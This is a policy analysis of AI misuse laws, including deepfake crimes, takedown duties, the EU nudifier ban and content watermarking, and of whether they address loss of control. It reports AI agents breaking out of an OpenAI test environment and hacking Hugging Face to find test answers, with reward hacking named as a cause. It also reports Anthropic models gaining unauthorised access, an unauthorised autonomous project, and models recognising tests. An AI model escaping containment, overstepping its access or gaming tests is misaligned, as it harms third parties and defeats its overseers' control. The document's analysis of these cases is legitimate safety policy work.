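# AI laws aimed at misuse and what they leave undone about loss of control

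## Misuse, loss of control, and how to tell which of them a rule addresses

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) address two dangers. The first is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice, a student makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, or a hacker gets help with malicious code. The second is loss of control, in which nobody means any harm but the system does something its makers did not want and cannot easily stop. Legislatures often begin with misuse. They have made it a crime to share certain deepfakes (realistic AI-made pictures, video or sound of real people), and they have passed or considered rules on labels for AI content, filters on what AI systems produce, identity checks on customers and penalties for using AI in a crime. Whether these measures also reduce the danger of losing control depends partly on the technology and partly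 on each statute's wording. Passing them could also make lawmakers either less or more willing to pass broader AI safety laws.

### What the terms mean

The most widely reviewed vocabulary for AI risks comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, into malicious use, malfunctions and what it calls systemic risks, such as lost jobs. Malicious use, or misuse in everyday language, means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally.

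Bengio and colleagues put loss of control in their second group, alongside ordinary failures such as invented facts. They reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would have to hold at once. The system would need the capability to undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring or carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use that capability harmfully. People would also have to run it somewhere that gave it the opportunity, for example with internet access or permission to execute code. Bengio and colleagues separately consider "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer step in.

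Misalignment is the usual explanation for the harmful propensity. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues also include aims that users or society did not intend, but a statute has to specify whose intentions count, and the developer is the party that can retrain the system. Developers train an AI model, the core program of a system, partly by rewarding the outputs they want, and the reward may only approximate what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Sometimes the model learns the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the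 agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Full loss of control remains hypothetical, and the cases on record are much smaller. To put large and small on one scale, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios from the literature along two axes: severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used economic damage as a stand-in for both, which is crude, and they warn that their boundaries are not exact. They ended up with three degrees:

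- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It falls short of the damage at which the US Department of Homeland Security counts an event as a national one.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and as permanent as an event can be. Their example is human extinction.

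How a law defines loss of control determines what it covers, and Stix and colleagues found no consensus on a definition. Bengio and colleagues require that control be very hard or impossible to regain, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily require that. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets an even lower threshold. Many deviations would qualify because the bill counts a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

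The line between misuse and loss of control is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, whether from malice or from a belief that AI ought to be free of it. That would be both misuse and loss of control, and a rule aimed at misusers might help. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a system with no wrong aims could malfunction and set off a loss of control, if people had already given it enough access. A law that required proof of bad intent would not cover that case.

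### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked those capabilities, including the ability to work alone for long on a complicated plan. But their evidence stops at December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Their judgement about working alone is now out of date, because in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents pursued an unauthorised project of their own for more than a week.

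The most systematic attempt to grade the evidence is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 earlier studies. It assesses how well each study supports the claim that AI systems have the properties that would make loss of control possible, using eight such properties drawn from the theoretical literature. Some studies bore on more than one property, so the review scores 25 pairings of study and property on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure (deception, for example, rather than memorised text). Content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

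Three authors independently gave scores of "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made a pairing "speculative". If most scores were "proceed with caution", the pairing was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the study's findings. If most were "reasonable", it was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The authors then combined the pairings into a verdict on each property and worked out how a stricter or more lenient rater might have changed it.

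| Property | Meaning | Studies | Verdict | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting alone towards goals | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
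| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well by a route the designers did not intend | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
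| Strategic deception | Inducing false beliefs to bring about some outcome | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps. This grade is not a probability, and a risk that receives it could still be large. The most common gap is a lack of realism. They rated no study "reasonable" for external validity, because the experiments ran in artificial settings, often with prompts that pushed the model towards the behaviour being studied. They suspect that this gap cannot be fully closed, because responsible researchers cannot test the most dangerous properties under real conditions.

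The verdict may be too high because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, and because Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Even so, they found the evidence no better than weak. The verdict may instead be too low because the studies cover models only up to mid-2025, more than a year behind the systems now in use. This lag may matter a lot for the one negative verdict, that situational awareness is weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues reached it largely because models had failed tests of situational awareness, whereas Bengio and colleagues reported that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The two findings are not about quite the same thing, because a model that recognises a public test may simply remember it, but a legislator would be unwise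 to rely on the older one.

Uuk and colleagues advise that policy distinguish loss of control from misuse, because loss of control originates inside the system and so needs different mitigations. They add that some properties, such as persuasion and autonomous replication, matter to both. That overlap is the reason to examine each misuse remedy before dismissing it.

### Where in a model's life each danger arises

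Developers first gather data and train the model on it for weeks or months, using many thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model with further rounds of examples and rewards. Misalignment starts during training, when the model learns an aim that nobody intended. Misuse is a minor concern at this stage, although an insider could tamper with the training or a thief could steal the model.

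The next stage is internal use, when the developer runs the model inside the company for testing or research, whether or not it is later released to the public. The users are employees, so there are no customers to identify, and there is no published content to label. A misaligned system may already be capable of harm at this stage, and it may run with fewer restraints than a public product because testers want to know the most it can do. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

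Misuse on any significant scale can happen only after a model is released. A company can sell access over the internet and keep the model on its own machines, or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, for anyone to download. It cannot recall published weights, and whoever downloads them can remove safeguards fairly easily. The next stage is output, when the model answers a request or acts on it and a filter may block the result. In the last stage, the content spreads, as when somebody posts a fake picture or sends a scam letter. By then a person has chosen to do harm, and the law can punish them. A misaligned system can also do damage after release, through the tools and permissions its users have given it, but a law on posting pictures does very little to prevent that.

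### Three questions to ask of any rule

State legislators in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report these counts in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers, and complain that the media call all of these bills "AI legislation", whether the subject is deepfakes, biased software or rogue AI. They propose sorting bills by the harm a bill addresses (why), the considerations that shape its design (how) and the actor it targets (where).

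Under "why", Curl and Rozenshtein list six harms: disinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Several of these, such as bias in hiring software, are neither misuse nor loss of control. Loss of control has no heading of its own, and the nearest laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, appear under security threats, alongside phishing and biological weapons. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and Stix and colleagues note that SB 53 includes loss of control among those incidents. Curl and Rozenshtein say their list is not comprehensive, so the missing heading is weak evidence of neglect, but it does show how easily loss of control can be overlooked in a category built around attackers.

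Their "how" consists of seven design factors, two of which bear directly on the difference between the dangers. The first is timing, or whether a law tries to prevent harm or responds to it afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is worth more where harm is fast or hard to reverse. Loss of control is hard to reverse by definition, so later penalties suit it poorly, even if they suit fraud well. The second is cost, which means the duty should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That may be the person who posts a forged picture, but when a model misbehaves in a company's own test, it can hardly be anyone except the company.

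"Where" covers a chain of seven kinds of actor: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, firms that build applications on the models, platforms and end users. Curl and Rozenshtein note that rules aimed near the start of this chain tend to be blunter, because they affect harmless uses as well as harmful ones. A criminal law against deepfakes is attractive partly because it avoids this by punishing one person for one act.

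The scheme distinguishes misuse rules from other rules by three questions: what event triggers the duty, who must act, and whether the rule still lowers risk when nobody intends harm.

A law against sharing sexual deepfakes is a misuse-specific remedy, one whose duty or penalty depends on a human user, a customer or a piece of harmful content. The trigger is a person's act of sharing, the user must refrain from it, and the law has no effect where no one intends harm. A duty to report serious incidents is a broader mechanism, one that binds the developer whatever the source of the danger, as required testing, safety plans and coverage of internal use also do. The developer must report an incident whatever caused it, and the report can lower risk even if everyone involved behaved well, because regulators and other developers can learn from it what went wrong. Whether a rule lowers risk when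 no one intends harm is sometimes a matter of degree. A filter installed to stop criminals may also occasionally stop a misaligned system, and its value then depends on how often it does so and at which stage of the model's life.

### A test case: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running internal tests of how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had deliberately left off safeguards that its public products carry, to measure the most the models could do. Without any human telling them to, the models got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6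 Sol, which the public could already use, also took part.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI received its own security alert on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day, and went public on 21 July. The agents had obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI also found that they had got into four accounts on other companies' services, but reported no effect on its own customers' data. According to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's defenders first turned to a leading American model for help, but its guardrails against cyberattacks got in the way, so they finished the job with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

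OpenAI locked the prototype away. By mid-August it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of that training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In a fuller account on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic said in July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

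The incident was a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. People contained it within days of noticing it, and the damage was limited. It falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define the term, though it would probably satisfy the looser wording of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Unlike the laboratory studies, it had a real victim outside the laboratory, and OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause. Because safeguards had been reduced, the incident is much better evidence of what such models can do when restraints are off than of how often a public product would behave this way.

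Judged by the three questions, misuse-specific remedies fit this case poorly. There was no customer whose identity could be checked, no outside user with a harmful plan, and no deceptive picture to label or take down. OpenAI had filters but had turned them off for a reason many testers would accept. Whether anyone had the criminal intent that computer-crime law requires is a separate legal question. During internal use, the developer was the party in a position to prevent the harm.

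Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, wrote about the incident in Lawfare, a legal publication, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) sets out three explanations then in circulation: OpenAI's models are wonderfully good, they are frighteningly good, or OpenAI was bad at containing them. Klonick favours the last. In her view, the company described its own control failure in a tone of awe, so its apology served as an advertisement shortly before an expected stock-market listing. She does not suggest that OpenAI staged anything. She argues that warnings which accept the industry's grandest claims also work as marketing, a pattern she calls "criti-hype", using the historian Lee Vinsel's term.

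She gives two reasons why this matters for law. First, legislators who mistake the problem will misjudge the trade-offs and may rush unnecessarily into a crude measure such as a compulsory kill switch, for which two members of Congress unveiled a bill the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Second, the mistake would be hard to undo. As she says of cookie notices, replacing a compliance regime is much harder than starting from nothing, even when people know it works badly. She argues that a kill switch addresses an overpowerful machine but not the faults she thinks the incident exposed: a company disabled its safeguards, set up its containment badly and put a third party at risk, with no outside oversight, no duty to disclose beforehand and no clear liability. Most AI rules, enacted or proposed, do not apply to internal use. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment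 and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests.

Later disclosures support much of this. OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But Klonick's summary, that the models escaped because someone left the door open, is too simple. OpenAI had given the test environment no direct internet access, and the models found a way through that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that OpenAI turned a major security failure into a publicity opportunity, but holds that the implications are real and extend well beyond one company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*,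 whose columnist discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, goes further and complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge those implications. The breach can be explained both by a careless firm and by models that exploit carelessness in unforeseen ways, and such models make carelessness more dangerous.

The disagreement matters less for sorting laws than its intensity suggests. Everything on Klonick's list would apply whether or not anyone meant harm, and so would the kill switch she dislikes. She and its sponsors disagree about which broader mechanism to choose, but neither side proposed to respond to the incident with a label, an identity check or a new crime.

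## Deepfake crimes and bans on tools that make them

Laws against sexual deepfakes followed a series of scandals. In October 2023, girls at high schools in Texas and New Jersey found that classmates had used AI apps to turn ordinary photos of them into nudes. Some of the girls and their parents later lobbied Congress. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on the social network X.

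Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. Mike Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology-policy blog Techdirt, recounts that around the start of 2026 Grok would alter pictures to put people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undress them. Musk at first played along. When the press pointed out that some pictures of children might be illegal, he said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested some users for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Other people have sued xAI, arguing that the company is liable, and in July 2026 xAI itself sued a user. Lawmakers face the same dispute over whether the person who asked for a picture or the company whose product made it should be held responsible.

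Politicians are frequent targets. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites in October 2026 for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. These figures include members with only an indirect link. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier (a tool that undresses people in photographs) next to a politician's biography or portrait. Many of the other traces were search-engine records of material that was gone or may never have existed.

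### Punishing the person who publishes

The simplest remedy is to make deepfakes a crime. By mid-2025, all but a few US states had passed a deepfake law covering sexual images, election material or both. The federal crime comes from the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate pictures of an identifiable person, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

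To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online, and also that:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

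When the forgery shows a minor, consent and public concern no longer matter. Prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Images that count as child pornography fall under separate, older laws. Publishing a forgery carries up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months or 30 months, respectively. Courts must also order restitution to the victim and confiscate any proceeds. The law exempts police work, good-faith medical, scientific or educational disclosures, and people who publish pictures of themselves.

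The Act punishes publishing and threats to publish. A person who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private commits no offence under the Act, and usually neither does the company whose software made the picture. But Grok itself posted pictures on X, and it is not obvious who "knowingly" published them.

In April 2026, someone in Ohio who had used AI to make and distribute such images became the first person convicted under the Act, according to LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*. That source is weak, and there seem to be no good figures on later convictions or on whether the Act deters anyone.

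A second federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. It would cover more people than the crime does, because a victim could sue whoever shared the picture and also whoever knowingly made it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a tracker of politicians' positions, puts the damages at $150,000, or $250,000 where the picture is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue, and labelling the picture as fake would be no defence. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House had still not voted on it as of 17 November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends, the bill's supporters will have to start again.

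### Making platforms take pictures down

The other half of the TAKE IT DOWN Act binds platforms. The U.S. Congress gave them until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. A request must be in writing and signed, identify the picture, state a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The duty covers public sites and apps that mainly carry users' own material, and any that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

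The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. Newsroom America reported on 20 May, a day after the deadline, that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to a complaint site if a platform did not remove their images within 48 hours. Public figures are lacking on how many pictures have come down and whether victims are better off.

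Even a well-enforced deadline has limits. Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's rules act only after the harm, rely on victims to find and report the pictures, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small and often offshore sites. The EU's rules set no deadline, so the American one is an improvement, and it also applies to small sites. But it still depends on the victim finding the picture first, and an offshore site may ignore the FTC.

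Free-speech advocates object to the Act on other grounds. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that Congress rushed it through despite serious concerns about due process and the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. The Act's text partly supports these concerns. Platforms have two days to decide whether to remove a picture. They are immune from claims over removing a lawful picture in good faith but risk a penalty for leaving an unlawful one up, so cautious platforms will tend to delete. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for contesting its removal.

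One reply is that US courts generally protect speech about purely private matters less than speech of public concern, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains. This helps defend the criminal provisions covering adults, which exclude matters of public concern, but it does less for the takedown duty, which has no such exclusion. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from a digital-rights group, presents the right to sue as specific enough to spare lawful speech. The Senate Judiciary Committee has meanwhile advanced a bill with a much wider takedown duty. It would make platforms remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

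### Banning the tool

The EU has targeted the makers of deepfake tools. Early in 2026, soon after the Grok scandal, Spain proposed adding a ban on these tools to a pending amendment of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected that February, Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), included the ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, and postponed some of the Act's other duties.

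It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The law then narrows the ban according to who is involved.

Providers, the companies that supply a system, break the ban in two cases. The first is when the system is intended to make such material. The second is when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light. The second case matters because the makers of a general image tool can always say they intended something else.

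Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system, break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act does not count private users as deployers, so a pupil who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home would instead be dealt with under ordinary criminal law.

The recitals, the law's explanatory preamble, list steps a provider might take to comply: clean its training data, train the model to refuse, filter outputs, restrict use, detect abuse and act on complaints. They treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recitals also exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts from the ban. Although the ban came soon after the Grok scandal, many of the bikini pictures of adults that caused the scandal would therefore probably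 be legal.

National authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A nudifier company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €140,000. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services, and that draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

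Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the EU's ban, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard appeared to be a tick-box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. Mantzarlis tested the sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

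This does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects identifiable people and a site could treat a real person's photograph differently. Mantzarlis therefore wants regulators either to see how the sites process uploads or to allow tests with donated photographs of real people. One day is also far too early to judge a ban. But enforcement is not ready everywhere. Austria had still not named a competent authority, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from the country's Green party.

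Closing the websites would leave the models they use available. At least two of the sites appeared to send photographs to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In July, a European watchdog reported that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in an image if simply asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Under the recitals, providers are expected to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, including whether the release was open source.

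Bans on tools also raise free-speech objections. In July 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's nudification ban. Masnick, who has no sympathy for nudifiers or Musk, thinks the suit is good because the law is badly drafted and overbroad. The EU's drafters tried to anticipate such a charge. In the recitals, they call the EU ban closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows depictions made with consent, and requires only reasonable measures from makers of general tools.

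### Applying the three questions

The crimes in the TAKE IT DOWN Act require an offender, and the takedown duty applies only when a victim reports a picture. When a model breaks out of a test environment or deceives its testers, there is usually no such picture, and a prison term cannot deter software. The Act could help if a misaligned system blackmailed an engineer with a fake nude, since quick removal would limit the damage, but it would do little else about loss of control.

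The EU ban is closer to a broader mechanism. It applies when a product that can produce the prohibited pictures is released without adequate safeguards, and it puts the duty to act on the provider. The second test for providers does not require intent to harm, so it could apply even to a system that produced such pictures unprompted. The ban is still a misuse-specific remedy, because it depends on one kind of harmful content. It also starts late in a model's life. According to the recitals, it should not stop providers from developing the capability, only from releasing a system without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal use, so the ban would have required nothing of OpenAI even if it had covered hacking.

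### The 2024 plan for the whole supply chain

Before the EU ban, Miotti and Wasil (2024) proposed a more ambitious version of the toolmaker's duty in *Combatting deepfakes*, written for Control AI, a campaign group that also warns about superintelligence. They argued that punishing users alone would fail because a handful of companies develop the models, billions of people can use them, and nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it. They therefore called for governments to ban deepfakes, including fraudulent and political ones, at every step.

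Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime, and victims could sue. Developers would be liable for negligence unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models from making deepfakes, that users could not easily bypass those steps, and that the training data held no illegal material. Companies that offer models or rent out computing power would have to monitor use, detect people trying to make deepfakes and cut them off. As a precedent for building limits into a product, Miotti and Wasil cited satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

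They also saw that a rule based on intent is weak. A British bill of the time would have made toolmakers liable, but perhaps only if prosecutors could prove they meant the tool for intimate images. A company could escape liability by claiming that it only wanted to help people edit pictures with consent. The EU's second test for providers closes that gap.

Neither Congress nor the EU has adopted the whole plan. The TAKE IT DOWN Act adopted the proposal to criminalize spreading deepfakes, but only for intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act, which would create the right to sue, is stalled in the House. The EU ban resembles the proposed duty for developers, but it covers only sexual material and relies more on regulators' fines than on negligence suits. The ban came two years after the paper and followed a scandal that could explain it on its own, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the paper had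 any influence. The proposals for suppliers further up the chain have made the least progress. In October 2026, Shultz and colleagues were still calling on the EU to require app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

Such duties could serve as a template for broader ones. Miotti and Wasil placed their plan within "systemic regulation", the idea that law should govern AI as a technology and not only its uses. Once a developer must show a regulator that its safeguards work and resist tampering, lawmakers could in principle extend the same duty from nude pictures to hacking or evading shutdown. Officials would already have some practice judging whether safeguards are adequate.

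AI-generated nude pictures are unusually easy to regulate because an inspector can request one, see whether it appears, and repeat the test the next day. This makes the EU's standard of "foreseeable and reproducible" workable. Loss of control is harder to test for. The July breakout exploited a previously unknown flaw, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A law that applied the EU's wording to loss of control would miss the failures that nobody had foreseen.

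## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

Most AI-made pictures, recordings and texts are lawful, and few legislators want to ban them outright. China, the EU and California have instead required companies to mark such content so that people can tell where it came from. The aim is mainly to prevent deception. California's legislature cites misinformation, fraud, extortion and other malicious uses as its reasons in the text of SB 1000, a September 2026 law (CalMatters, 2026).

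### How the marks work

The simplest kind of mark is a notice that people can see or hear without special software. It can be a caption, a badge beside a post or a spoken line at the start of a recording.

Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin that travels with the file. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a program makes a picture, it records which tool made the picture and when, adds a fingerprint, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. The fingerprint is a string of characters computed from the picture. Anyone's software can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature, and the check fails if the picture or the record has been altered. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that this makes tampering evident but does not stop anyone from removing the record. The standard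 therefore lets a tool add an invisible watermark or a fingerprint lookup, which can lead back to a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and picking one partly at random. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly raises the probabilities of the tokens in one half, called the green half. The split changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern.

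Suppose that each token is a word, that green words would normally make up half of a text, and that the software multiplies their weight by 1.5. Their share rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 60%. A detector with the key repeats the split for each word of a 400-word text and counts 240 green words. An unmarked text would have about 200, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The count of 240 is four standard deviations above 200, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 25,000 unmarked texts.

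Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. In a watermarked text of 100 words, the detector would find 60 green words, while an unmarked text would average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. About one unmarked text in 35 would score 60 or more by chance, so a service that checked a million short texts by human authors would wrongly flag about 28,000 of them. The method also leaves little pattern where only one continuation makes sense, as often happens in computer code, because it depends on the model having a choice of words.

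All these marks can disappear in ordinary handling, and people can remove them on purpose. Some AI systems never add any. So a missing mark is very weak evidence that a person made something, although a verified mark is good evidence that AI did.

### What the law requires in December 2026

| Place | Date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services and platforms | Add hidden metadata, and visible labels where content could mislead; check uploads for marks |
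| EU | 2 August 2026 | Providers | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| EU | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Providers | Add machine-readable marks and offer a way to detect them |
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Deployers | Visibly label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
| California | 2 August 2026; new version since 30 September 2026 | Providers | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio; offer a free tool to check them |
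| California | 1 January 2027 | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect and display origin data, and not knowingly strip it |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Sites that host AI models | Not knowingly offer systems that fail the hidden-mark rule |
| California | 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users include origin data in what they record |

The EU duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this year's amendment delayed other parts of the Act but left the substance of these duties unchanged. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give more detail. Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of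 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower).

The duty to add a visible label has large gaps. People who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media do not have to label them, although the company behind the tool must still add a hidden mark. A text on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Platforms that only pass content on have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

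Independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for complying, which the Commission published on 10 June (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Companies can use such a code to demonstrate compliance if it passes an official assessment. Companies that do not join it can expect more questions from regulators.

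California's act helped shape the European rules, according to a statement by the chairs of the group that worked on marking, carried in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. SB 1000 rewrote the act within two months of its taking effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the changes in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers any system that generates such content and is open to the public in California, with a few exemptions. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. One reason the legislature gave for the rewrite was that visible and hidden marks damage trust when they contradict each other.

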